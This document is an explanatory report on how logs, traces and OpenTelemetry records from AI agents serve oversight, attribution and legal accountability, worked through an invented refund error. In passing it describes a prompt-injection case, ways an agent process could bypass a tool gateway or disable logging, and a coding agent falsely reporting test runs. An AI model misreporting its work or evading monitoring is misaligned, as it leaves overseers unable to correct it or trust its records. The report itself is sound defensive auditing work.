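# Runtime telemetry as evidence for overseeing AI systems and holding people to account for them

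## What runtime telemetry is and what it is used to prove

Runtime telemetry is the records that a computer system and its surroundings produce while the system runs. A web server logs every page it delivers, a network device logs each connection, and an electronic door lock stores the time and card number. For decades hardly anyone except system administrators was interested in these records, but AI agents have widened the audience. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending email, changing a database or paying out money, with little human supervision. When an agent does something nobody wanted, there is often no human eyewitness, so supervisors, investigators and courts have to work from whatever the machines recorded.

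### One refund and its records

The smallest unit is the record of a single event. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards agency, defines an event as any action that happens on a computer system, such as a login or the opening of a file. A log is a time-ordered series of event records. Here is one invented record, from the log of a company whose support agent handles refunds:

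```
time=2026-03-12T14:07:31Z  run=8f21  account=refund-agent
action=issue_refund  order=55310  amount=4000.00  currency=EUR
approved_by=staff-22  result=success
```

NIST recommends that an event record include the time, the user ID, the program or command, and the result. This record includes all of those, along with the order, the amount, and the account of the support worker who approved the payment.

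The company owed its customer 400, but the customer received 4,000. The agent had looked up the order and asked for a human approval, and the worker behind staff-22 had clicked "approve". Nobody can tell from this line what caused the error. The worker may have approved 4,000 without looking carefully. The agent may have shown 400 on the approval screen and then ordered a payment of 4,000. Or software in between may have turned "400.0" into "4000" by dropping the decimal point.

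Choosing among these explanations takes more records, which come from different parts of the system. The language model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that assembles its input and executes its tool calls, which are the model's requests to use another program (here, the one that pays refunds). The transcript is the full text of one agent run, including the instructions, the tool calls and their results. It may also include the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. A trace is the linked records of one task, divided into timed steps called spans. An engineer can use it to see, for example, that the approval took forty seconds and the payment call a third of a second. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, treats "trace" as another word for transcript.

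The records also sit with different organisations. The operator ("deployer" in EU law), which is the company that runs the agent for its own purposes, has the harness's log and whatever the approval screen stored. The provider, which is the company that developed the model and supplies it to others, may hold the model's input and output text, though perhaps not for long. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that some cloud providers offered certain customers a no-logging option, and that Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. The payment service has the request it received and the transfer it made, but it cannot see the conversation with the customer.

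### Self-accounts and outside observations

Some of these records are a system's account of itself, and others are observations by something outside it. An agent's chain of thought and its closing message that a refund has gone through are self-accounts, while the payment service's entry for the transfer is an observation. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its guidance to engineers on testing agents. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

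Distinguishing an agent's own records from those made by other systems is good practice in testing, and in a dispute it determines how much a record is worth. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot by itself provide non-repudiation, meaning proof that a party cannot later deny. The paper is a work-in-progress proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It calls for tools and services to record each request as they receive it, regardless of what the agent reports having sent.

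Whether a log counts as outside evidence depends on whose account is being checked. The harness observes the model from outside, so its log is a decent check on the model's account of what it did. But the harness belongs to the company, so in a dispute between the company and a customer, the log is only the company's own account. The payment service is further removed and so has less information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz complain that traditional logs typically capture "payment executed" without linking it to any approval, and the payment service could offer roughly that much here. It also has a stake in the outcome, since a fault in its own interface might have dropped the decimal point. An investigator wants both kinds of record and learns most from the places where they disagree.

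### What each use demands of the evidence

People use telemetry for oversight while a system runs, for attribution after something has happened, and for accountability before a regulator, a customer or a court. A record that is sufficient for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

Oversight can work with weak evidence because a false alarm does little harm. If a monitoring program holds a refund ten times the usual size for a person to check, the worst case is that a customer waits an hour. Oversight does not need a stored record either. Chan and colleagues compare the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately, with the chat logs that the company might keep for later analysis; a firm can run the filter and keep no logs. Supervisors do need speed and the right signal. Microsoft's security guidance for AI systems describes an email agent that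 asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and passes them along, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to strangers. Throughout, the usual health measurements (errors, delays, failures) look normal. Real-time checks also catch only what a program can recognise at that moment, which in practice favours clear rules. If the refund company had required human approval for any payment above 500, the 4,000 refund would have passed this check, because there was an approval on file.

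Attribution means establishing which system, credential, person or organisation an action came from. It requires more than a suspicion, because an investigator has to rule out the rival explanations. To clear the worker, she needs the amount that the approval screen displayed. To separate a model error from a harness error, she needs the tool call as the model wrote it and the request as the harness sent it. If one record is missing, she can be left unable to decide between two explanations. An engineer inside the company can still rerun the software, ask the worker what he remembers and settle for "almost certainly the decimal point". If she is wrong, the company repairs the wrong component and discovers the mistake when the problem recurs.

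When telemetry is used for accountability, the audience changes to a regulator or judge who was not there, cannot rerun anything, and hears from parties who each have a stake in the answer. The company has lost 3,600. The worker insists that he approved 400 and may lose his job over it, and the provider and the payment service would each prefer the fault to lie elsewhere. The standard of proof isn't necessarily higher, since an ordinary civil claim in England or the United States needs only to be more likely true than not. But an opponent can attack the record by asking who kept it, who could have edited it, and what is missing from it. The evidence has to persuade someone who starts from the possibility that the record-keeper is mistaken or lying. Long before AI agents, NIST observed that the integrity of an audit trail may matter most when it becomes legal evidence, and suggested that protecting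 it could mean printing and signing the logs every day.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say an outsider wants to know three things: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They call a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for anyone to answer these questions, and they claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That is true on their definition of accountability, which includes assigning responsibility for a violation, but it is too strong as a claim about liability. If the agent had paid 40 instead of 400, the customer could have recovered the difference with an order confirmation and a bank statement, without a court needing to know which piece of software dropped the zero. The detailed records are useful for deciding which of several parties behind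 the scenes should bear the loss.

### Integrity, completeness and truth at entry

When someone calls a log "reliable", they may mean any of three things. Integrity means that a record has not changed since it was written. Completeness means that the system recorded every event it should have. Truth at entry means that a record was accurate when it was written. A log can easily have one of these properties without the others. In the refund example, suppose that the worker did approve 400 but the harness sent 4,000.

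A log can have integrity but still be inaccurate and incomplete. For example, a harness might copy the amount from the approval form, log a refund of 400 as its only entry, and leave out the approval itself. If nobody changes the file afterwards, the log will pass every test for tampering, even though the refund amount is wrong and the approval is missing.

A log can be complete but inaccurate. Suppose the harness writes an entry for each event, from the customer's first message to the confirmation of payment, but again records 400 in the payment entry. Later, an administrator changes staff-22 to staff-31 in another entry to protect a friend. No event is missing from this log, but the payment entry was wrong when it was written, and the administrator's change made the other entry wrong.

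A log entry can be accurate when it is written but leave out relevant events and be open to later alteration. For example, the harness correctly logs a payment of 4,000 but never records the approval, and a week later somebody deletes a zero, so the log shows 400.

The distinction matters because fixing one defect usually doesn't fix the others. If a third party had kept a fingerprint of the file from the first day, a comparison would expose the deleted zero. It would not catch the amount that the harness copied from the wrong place, or supply an approval that no program recorded. Some properties also matter more for some uses than for others. A supervisor watching live mostly needs the signal to be accurate, since there has been little time for anyone to alter it. For an investigator, gaps are the biggest problem. A court may need all three properties, and integrity tends to get the most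 attention, perhaps because it is the one that mathematics can help with.

MacNeil (2011), in *Trust and professional identity*, recounts how evidence scholars and historians came to separate a record's reliability from its authenticity, long before computers. Reliability meant its truth as a statement of facts, and authenticity covered its identity and integrity. They judged reliability by how close the observer and the recorder had been to the facts. By the same test, a record from the program that sent a payment is more reliable than one from a program that summarised the day's payments overnight. Duranti and Rogers (2012), in *Trust in digital records*, rest reliability on the competence of the author, the completeness of the record and the controls on its creation, and they note that digital forensics judges computer-generated records by the reliability of the software. Including completeness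 in reliability does little harm for a single deed or certificate, where a missing clause is a defect in the document. But a log can mislead by omitting an entry even if every entry it contains is accurate, so completeness is better judged separately for telemetry.

### From ledgers to agents

Checking people's accounts of themselves against outside records is a practice that comes from bookkeeping. An auditor traces a ledger entry back to an invoice and compares the firm's cash book with the bank's statement, because the firm didn't write the statement. Audit trails in computing also come from bookkeeping. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's report by James P. Anderson Co. for an unnamed client, notes that the machine records then available to security staff originated in billing and accounting. It found that security audit trails were "rarely complete"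 where they were kept at all.

The report describes a "clandestine user" who seizes supervisory control of a machine and either works below the level at which it records activity or switches the recording off. Analysts won't find this user's activity in the logs. James P. Anderson Co. proposed giving each major component of a machine its own independent audit trail. In a network, an intruder would then have to subvert every point between entry and target to stay hidden. The report acknowledged that scattered records take more work to compile and read.

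The US government turned such ideas into requirements during the 1980s. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) sets the objective that auditors can trace an event to the specific individual or process that acted, or to the one on whose behalf it acted. The last phrase fits an agent acting for a company well. In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, Lunt (1988) described auditing as the last line of defence because no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority. The same limit applies to the refund agent, which had every permission it needed to pay out 4,000.

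Aviation supplied the other model, the flight recorder. It stores time-stamped data in a unit built to survive a crash, and it deliberately keeps only recent data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically holds the latest 17 to 25 hours and overwrites the rest, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. This works because a crash is noticed immediately and stops the recording at the moment investigators care about. But a bookkeeper may not notice an agent's wrong refund until three weeks later, and the agent will have kept working all that time. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may need to be kept for a significant period after the agents they describe have stopped running, because some harms are slow and spread over many cases.

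In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system have the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously record the system's sensor data and relevant internal status, so that investigators could discover how and why the system caused an accident. They thought this essential to establishing responsibility and winning public trust. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard for such a recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) and invited comments on it.

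Software agents have no physical body in which to install a recorder, and their actions take effect on other people's computers. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, therefore spreads the recording across the parties involved. It assesses identifiers that mark an action as coming from an agent, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that both operators and tool providers would keep. One advantage of agents over human staff, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, is that developers can build them to record their own activity automatically and in detail. But Nian and colleagues judged in 2026 that most deployed agent systems still did not let an auditor answer questions with confidence, because records often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, and little protects the rest from undetected changes. They had no census of deployments to draw on, and their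 own survey of security weaknesses covered six open-source projects.

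## How an agent's actions become records

Several machines handled the steps between the customer's complaint and the arrival of the 4,000 refund in their bank account, and each could have kept a record. An investigator can look in five places: the model provider's servers, the harness, the tool gateway, the operating system and network, and the payment service. These places differ in what they can record and in how easily the agent's own process could interfere with the record. The agent's process is the running program on the company's machine that contains the harness and carries out the agent's commands.

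### Five observation points

The provider's servers receive the text that the harness sends to the model and produce the text that comes back. If the provider keeps both, its records contain the payment request exactly as the model wrote it, for example `issue_refund(order=55310, amount=400.0)`. They don't show what the harness did next. The provider learns the result only when the harness includes it in the model's next input, so if the harness writes "refunded 400", the provider will store that whether or not it is true. The agent's process cannot edit files on the provider's servers, but it supplies all of the input. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware has no such outside copy.

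The harness can record the widest range of events. Besides the model's input and output, it handles the approval screen, the click from staff-22 and the payment request. Microsoft recommends logging most of this, including the arguments of each tool call, the origin of any retrieved material and the permissions in force at the time. The harness can't record what happens inside the programs it calls. It is also the observation point most exposed to the agent, because the logging code often runs in the same process as the agent, or at least on the same machine as the commands the model issues. A bug that corrupts an amount can also corrupt the log entry, and a command that fills the disk can stop the logging.

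Some companies put a tool gateway between the harness and the tools, a separate program that receives each tool call, checks whether the agent may make it, and forwards it. The gateway's log can hold the arguments as the harness sent them and the tool's reply. It contains nothing about the conversation, and it records the approval only if that also goes through the gateway. If the gateway runs on its own machine under its own account, the agent's process can't rewrite the log, but it may be able to bypass the gateway. For example, an agent that can run shell commands and read the payment key from a file can contact the payment service directly, and the gateway will have no record of it.

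At a lower level, the operating system can record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and network equipment can record the connections. For the refund, these records would show an exchange of perhaps a few hundred bytes between the company's machine and the payment service, but encryption would hide the refund amount. An ordinary program can't alter these records. A program with administrator rights can often switch off recording on its own machine, but those rights don't let it do so on a separate network device.

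The payment service records the request it received and the transfer it made, so its records are the best source for what the customer received, but they don't show why the transfer was requested. The service identifies the sender by a credential, so if the company's nightly billing script uses the same key as the refund agent, its records don't distinguish the two. The agent's process can affect these records through the requests it sends, but it can't change them afterward.

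Together, these sources can settle what went wrong, because each explanation leaves a different pattern of amounts:

| What went wrong | Approval screen (harness) | Payment call as the model wrote it (provider) | Request as the harness sent it (gateway) | Transfer (payment service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker approved 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The model asked for approval of 400 and then ordered 4,000 | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
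| The harness dropped the decimal point | 400 | 400.0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The payment service dropped the decimal point | 400 | 400.0 | 400.0 | 4,000 |

Investigators need the provider's copy to tell a model error from a harness error, and the gateway's log to tell a harness error from a fault at the payment service. The harness could log both amounts itself, but then the evidence would come from a component that may have caused the error.

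### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

To use records from several places, an investigator has to match them up. Traces provide shared identifiers for this. When the refund run starts, the harness generates a trace ID. Each step then creates a span, a record with its own ID, the ID of the step that started it, a start time and a duration. When one program calls another, it can send the trace ID with the request so that the second program records its spans under the same trace.

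OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes a common format for these records and software to produce them. In April 2024 it formed a group to standardise the fields for generative AI, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from a database vendor. Under the group's conventions, the refund would look roughly like this, with invented values and shortened identifiers:

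```
trace 8f21, 2026-03-12                   start (UTC)   duration
invoke_agent refund-agent                14:06:44.6    48.1 s
  chat model-a                           14:06:44.6     2.0 s
  execute_tool lookup_order              14:06:46.6     0.2 s
  chat model-a                           14:06:46.8     2.2 s
  execute_tool request_approval          14:06:49.0    40.0 s
  chat model-a                           14:07:29.0     1.9 s
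  execute_tool issue_refund              14:07:30.9     0.3 s
  chat model-a                           14:07:31.2     1.5 s
```

The "chat" spans are calls to the model. Here are the main fields of the model call that ordered the payment, and of the payment itself:

```
span_id=c6  parent_span_id=a1
gen_ai.operation.name=chat
gen_ai.provider.name=provider-x
gen_ai.request.model=model-a
gen_ai.response.model=model-a-2026-02
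gen_ai.usage.input_tokens=2841
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens=42
gen_ai.response.finish_reasons=["tool_calls"]

span_id=c7  parent_span_id=a1
gen_ai.operation.name=execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name=issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments=   (off by default)
gen_ai.tool.call.result=      (off by default)
```

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that, by default, the software captures only metadata such as model names, durations and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process). It leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. With these settings, the company's trace shows that the agent called a refund tool and that the approval step took forty seconds. It doesn't show the amount, and it doesn't contain the information for any cell of the table above.

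Microsoft, by contrast, calls logs of prompts and responses essential for reconstructing an attack, although it wants privacy and retention rules to govern them. As a compromise, an operator can put the full text in a separate store with its own access rules and keep only a reference to it in the span. Greptime reports that the conventions recommend this for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. Leaving the arguments out entirely seems a poor choice for an agent that pays out money.

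Metadata can also be wrong or missing. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the recording software should enter the provider's name to its "best knowledge", since a service that uses OpenAI's interface may pass requests to another company's model. This is one reason to record both the model the harness requested and the model that answered. The conventions also include a conversation ID, but the software should fill it in only when it has one readily available. Without that ID, if a customer complains on Monday and accepts a refund on Thursday, there may be nothing to connect the two traces.

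Traces can also break at the boundary between agent and tool. Many agents reach their tools through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Greptime describes agents and tool servers producing separate traces of the same call. Version 1.39 of the conventions introduced a way to join these traces, which works if both sides pass on the trace ID. A payment service at another company may not, and the investigator then has to match its records to the agent's by order number, amount and time. This is harder when the amount is in dispute.

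The conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the software vendor TrueFoundry's site. Their official status is "Development", which means field names may change, and some already have. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but older recording software still uses the old format by default. Someone who searches traces for the new name can miss every record from a program that nobody switched over. Support also varies by product. In OpenTelemetry's 2026 walkthrough, the coding assistant in VS Code exported full traces, OpenAI's Codex exported logs and metrics, and trace support in Anthropic's Claude Code was in beta.

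### What MI9 and Traccia add

OpenTelemetry's fields mostly help engineers find faults and control costs. Two projects extend them for governance, so that a program can check an agent's behaviour against rules and a company can show the results to outsiders.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the model risk department of the bank Barclays, proposed a schema with three kinds of event. Action events, such as `tool.invoke`, largely overlap with what OpenTelemetry records. Coordination events cover messages between agents, the creation of sub-agents and requests for human help. Cognitive events, such as `goal.set` and `memory.read`, cover changes to the agent's goals and plans, and its use of stored memory. Each event carries the agent's identity, its risk tier and the relevant policy, and a program can then check rules that span several events. In one example, a manager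 must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds, or the program may report a violation. Like a simple approval threshold, this rule could let the wrong refund through. To catch it, the rule would also have to compare the two amounts.

The cognitive events are the new part of the schema and the weakest as evidence. The recording software has to take them from the model's text or the agent framework's internal state, so they are self-reports. Frameworks that let outside code hook into each step can supply them, but thin wrappers around a provider's interface mostly expose actions.

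Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, against 93.98% for OpenTelemetry with a rule-checking program and 68.52% for a similar set-up with LangSmith, a commercial tracing product. But neither of the other set-ups had the cognitive events, so the comparison shows little more than that a monitor does worse with less information. The OpenTelemetry set-up also caught nearly all the violations without those events, which counts against the paper's claim that most violations originate in cognitive behaviour that conventional tools can't observe. No real agent produced any of the logs, and Wang and colleagues say that the results still need validation in live systems.

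Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, described a product from their company, Algen.AI, that turns OpenTelemetry traces into compliance files. A developer adds a short set-up call to an application, and Traccia hooks into the application's calls to model providers. It attaches the system's risk class, cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the model's input and output, and labels that link records to articles of the EU AI Act. It also flags model calls that ran without a safety check, which an engineer reading the trace could easily overlook because a check that never ran does not appear there.

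Traccia's records start inside the application's own process, however, so if the harness gives it the wrong text, the hash will preserve the wrong text. The supporting evidence is a worked example, in which a loan-approval assistant produces the expected files, and the vendor's own comparison of Traccia's features with those of eight rival products. Naik and colleagues did not measure how many events the software captures or misses. They say that it mostly works in an "observe and alert" mode and that it cannot determine legal conformity.

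### Between the transcript and the machine

A transcript contains the text of tool calls and their results, but doesn't record what the computer did in between. Suppose the payment service responds too slowly, so the harness times out and resends the request. The customer may receive two refunds of 400, but the transcript will contain one call and one success message, because the harness returned only one result for the model's one call.

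The gap between what an agent does and what its transcript shows is wider for agents that run code. Suppose a coding agent runs `./run_tests.sh` and gets back "all tests passed". The script may have started a second program, downloaded a file and opened the customer database, none of which appears in the transcript. The agent's closing message may also describe a test run that never took place.

System-level observation narrows this gap because a program needs the operating system to start another program, open a file or use the network. A recorder at that level can log these actions without relying on the agent to report them. It can also trace them to the agent by following each process back to its parent, for example from a download to the script that started it, then to the shell and the harness. If the agent claims to have run the tests but the recorder shows no test program starting,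 the claim is probably false, provided that the recorder was working and the tests were supposed to run on that machine.

These records have their own limits. When the script hands a job to a scheduler that was already running, the job is no longer a descendant of the harness, and the investigator has to use timing to connect them. One command can produce thousands of file events. The records also contain almost nothing about purpose. They can show that a program read `customers.db` and sent two megabytes to an outside address, but not whether this was theft or the nightly backup. The transcript may contain the instruction that explains it. To learn both what happened and why, an investigator has to join the records to the transcript, usually by process ID and time.

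Operating system records add less in the refund case, because the important work took place on another company's machine. They could help with the double payment, since network records might show two exchanges with the payment service where the transcript has one call. But if the program reused a single connection, the two exchanges may be hard to tell apart.

### Ordinary causes of missing records

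Records are usually incomplete for ordinary reasons rather than because someone tampered with them. The most common reason is probably sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of the records. Agents make sampling tempting because their traces can include deeply nested runs, large texts and many repeated model calls, and the cost of keeping them grows quickly, according to *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, a guide by the consultancy Rubinlake.

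A company's sampling method matters as much as its sampling rate. Reconstructing the refund takes five spans: the order lookup, the model call that requested approval, the approval, the model call that ordered the payment, and the payment. If the company keeps 10% of spans and decides separately for each one, the chance of keeping all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the chance of keeping none is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it instead makes one decision per trace and applies it to every span, the chance of keeping all five is 10%. Both methods keep a tenth of the spans on average, so the average storage bill is the same.

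Whole-trace sampling is fine for finding a recurrent bug. If the decimal fault affected thirty refunds, the company would keep three complete traces on average, and the chance of keeping none would be about 4%. But if a customer disputes one particular refund, there is a 90% chance that the company kept no trace of it.

A program that decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it has little information. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the operation, provider, model and server address should be available at that point, but none of these distinguishes a refund of 4,000 from one of 400. A program that waits until the trace is complete can keep every trace with an error or a long delay, but that rule would not select the wrong refund, which returned "success" in a third of a second. A better rule for this agent would be to keep every trace that contains a payment and sample the rest.

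Truncation removes part of a record that the company kept. OpenTelemetry allows recording software to cut long messages. If the software keeps only the beginning of a long conversation, the amount that the customer and the agent agreed on at the end will be lost. By default, Traccia limits the nesting of spans to ten levels to prevent a program that keeps calling itself from exhausting the machine's memory. The limit is reasonable, but it leaves out the deeper levels that an engineer would want to see when investigating a runaway chain of sub-agents.

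Redaction removes details to protect the people in the records. Traccia can search for patterns such as email addresses and replace them before the data leaves the application. In the loan example, the model also received the redacted text, so the record matches what the model read but not what the customer wrote. Pattern searches don't take relevance into account, so a rule that removes long numbers to catch bank cards may also remove the order number that links the refund to the payment service's records. If the software redacts before export and keeps no original, nobody can restore the missing details.

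Clock errors can put records in the wrong order even when none are missing. In the refund trace, the approval ended at 14:07:29 and the payment began about two seconds later. If the approval system's clock is five seconds fast, its log will put the approval at 14:07:34, and the agent will appear to have paid without permission. An approval number in the payment request would show the true order even if the clocks were wrong.

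Late records can mislead automatic checks in the same way. Wang and colleagues say that events arriving too late for MI9 to reorder may make it miss violations but never report false ones. This seems to conflict with their own 60-second rule. If the manager approves in time but the record arrives after two minutes, it seems the program would have to report a violation that didn't happen.

Finally, the machine running the agent may shut down before it has sent its records. Operators often run an agent in a container, an isolated environment that is created for one task and then deleted along with its files. Recording software typically completes a span's record only when the step ends, holds it in memory and sends it with others in a batch. A container can be programmed to send its last batch before a normal shutdown, but it usually can't do so if it runs out of memory or loses power. If that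 happens just after the harness sends the payment request, the payment service will have a record of a transfer of 4,000, but the company will have no span for the step that caused it.

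## What a record must contain to answer an auditor's question

A company that avoids sampling, truncation and lost batches may still be unable to answer an auditor's question if its software never recorded the relevant details. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues try to specify these details in advance, and they give formulas for measuring how far a record falls short.

Auditing means reconstructing what happened from the evidence, and auditability is what makes accountability possible. A company can pay for an audit after a dispute has begun, but whether its system is auditable depends on what its software recorded when the events occurred.

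### The five parts of a verdict

On this account, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each part requires something different from the record:

| Part of the verdict | Condition on the record | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability: enough detail to reconstruct what the system did | The agent paid 4,000 on order 55310 |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage: the phases around the action, including retries, refusals and approvals | The payment followed a worker's approval |
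| ν, compliance | Policy checkability: every field that the rule refers to | Whether the amount paid matched the amount approved |
| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution: the chain from whatever acted back to whoever started the task | Refund tool, agent, customer |
| σ, the integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity: protection against unnoticed changes | For example, a digital signature on the log |

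The framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "a worker must approve this payment first". It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge what the text reveals.

Nian and colleagues argue that there are exactly five conditions because the verdict has five parts. This leaves open why a verdict should have these parts, and they acknowledge having no formal proof that the list is complete. A possible sixth condition is that entries be true when they are recorded, and the refund example shows what happens without it.

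### Scoring the refund

For this calculation, suppose the worker declined the agent's first approval request and accepted the second. The run then has four actions that matter to an auditor: the order lookup, two approval requests and the payment. Suppose also that the company has four rules. The agent must look up an order before paying, it may make only one payment per run, a worker must approve any payment above 500, and the amount paid must equal the amount approved.

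The company could keep either a metadata-only trace, which is OpenTelemetry's default and has tool names and times, or a full trace, which adds the arguments, the results, and the accounts of the worker and the customer. To reconstruct the lookup or the payment, an auditor needs the time, tool, order number and amount. For each approval request, she needs the time, tool, amount displayed, worker and decision.

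| Measure | Formula | Metadata-only trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | Relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Record fidelity | Average, over the recorded actions, of (needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields) | (2/4 + 2/5 + 2/5 + 2/4) ÷ 4 = 0.45 | 1 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phases that the record identifies ÷ phases that occurred | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |
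| Policy decidability | Rules that the record can settle ÷ all rules | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a complete chain ÷ all relevant actions | 0/4 = 0 | 4/4 = 1 |

The metadata-only trace gets a perfect score for action coverage even though it contains no amounts, which is why the framework also measures fidelity. For lifecycle coverage, the five phases are the lookup, the first approval request, the renewed request after the refusal, the payment and the reply to the customer. The metadata-only trace contains two approval spans but not their results, so an auditor can't tell that the worker refused the first request. An agent that kept asking until somebody approved would leave the same kind of trace as one that needed approval for two separate matters. The framework also measures gap burden, the total size of the missing phases in steps or seconds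 (here, one step), because a trace that lacks one phase in ten might be missing a moment or most of the run.

For attribution completeness, an action counts as attributed only if the trace records all of its links. The metadata-only trace records two of the payment's three links, the refund tool and the agent, but not the customer, so the payment counts as unattributed.

The full trace gets a perfect score on all five measures but can still produce the wrong verdict. Suppose the harness logs the payment call as the model wrote it, with an amount of 400.0, then drops the decimal point when it sends the request, so the customer receives 4,000. The trace contains an approval and a payment of 400 each, so a program checking the fourth rule would find that the company complied. The five formulas check whether fields are present, and the framework's separate integrity scale, which runs from no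 protection to digital signatures, grades only the protection against later changes. Neither the formulas nor the scale checks the amount against the payment service's records.

The denominators are also hard to establish in practice. To calculate action coverage, an auditor has to know how many relevant actions took place, including those that the record omits. Engineers know this number when they run a test, but an auditor in a dispute usually doesn't. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for phases, where a gap may mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. They suggest that software might have to mark the start and end of every phase.

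They call a run auditable when all the measures reach thresholds chosen for that deployment, but they offer no guidance on choosing the thresholds. By convention, a company with no written rules gets a perfect score for policy decidability. The measures are therefore more useful as a checklist for designers than as a certificate for outsiders. The accompanying "Auditability Card" may be easier to adopt. On it, the maker of an agent system discloses which actions, phases, rules and chains of responsibility the system's records cover, what protects the records, and what happens when logs are missing.

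### What one missing field does

Nian and colleagues also prove that a rule is undecidable from the record if a field it needs is missing from every step record that could help decide whether the system followed the rule.

To decide whether a rule was followed, an auditor needs every field that the rule refers to. She may combine fields from different steps, but if a field is missing from the records of every relevant step, combining those records won't supply it, so she can't decide.

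Suppose the refund company's log format has fields for the time, order, amount, account and result, but none for approval. The log has an entry for a payment of 4,000. The entry would look the same whether a worker approved the payment or the agent never asked for approval, so the auditor can't tell whether the payment broke the rule for amounts above 500. More entries in the same format wouldn't help her. If the format did include an approval field, and the software filled it in reliably, a blank in that field would be evidence of a violation.

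The proposition is a little too strict for rules with conditions. A payment of 40 complies with the approval rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the amount is enough to decide compliance. But each rule in the framework has a fixed list of required fields, and the list for this rule includes approval, so the payment of 40 also counts as undecidable when the approval field is missing. Making the list depend on the case would fix this, and the payment of 4,000 would remain undecidable.

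A record can include more than one log. If the approval screen has its own database, the auditor can join it to the payment log to check whether the rule was followed, even when the payment log alone isn't enough. But later analysis can't recreate the worker's decision if no machine stored it and it left no trace elsewhere.

### Evidence from three tools

Nian and colleagues support the framework with studies of three tools, all built by members of their own group. The studies test separate parts of the framework, and none demonstrates a complete audit of a single deployed system.

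A scan of six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, was meant to estimate how ready public agent software is for auditing. The scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), reads code and configuration files without running them. For example, it looks for ways that text from a user or a model could reach a command that executes code. On a benchmark with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. In the six projects, it reported 617 security findings and rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

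The scan found security flaws, not missing records, so it is good evidence that agent developers neglect security but weak evidence about their records. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is sometimes right, because an attacker who can run commands through a badly written tool may also be able to edit the log on the same machine. But a refund tool that accepts any amount from the model is insecure and may still log every amount correctly, and a tool with flawless input checks may log nothing.

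The 617 findings may also include many false positives. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the scanner raised 680 findings, and automatic triage dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design, so the false-positive rate may not carry over to the six projects. But Nian and colleagues report no similar triage for the 617, beyond placing 134 of them in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

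A second tool addresses the worry that thorough checking and recording would slow agents down. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that intercepts each tool call after the model writes it and before the harness executes it. The program pauses the agent, searches the call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and adds the decision to a signed log. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond.

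Yuan and colleagues list the interception, the exchange with the checking program and the checks themselves as parts of this delay. They don't mention writing the log entry, but that step probably takes little time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another system for checking tool calls, reports 0.73 microseconds for each protected log entry. Delay is therefore a weak reason for leaving out records, at least when the checking program runs nearby and no person has to approve the call.

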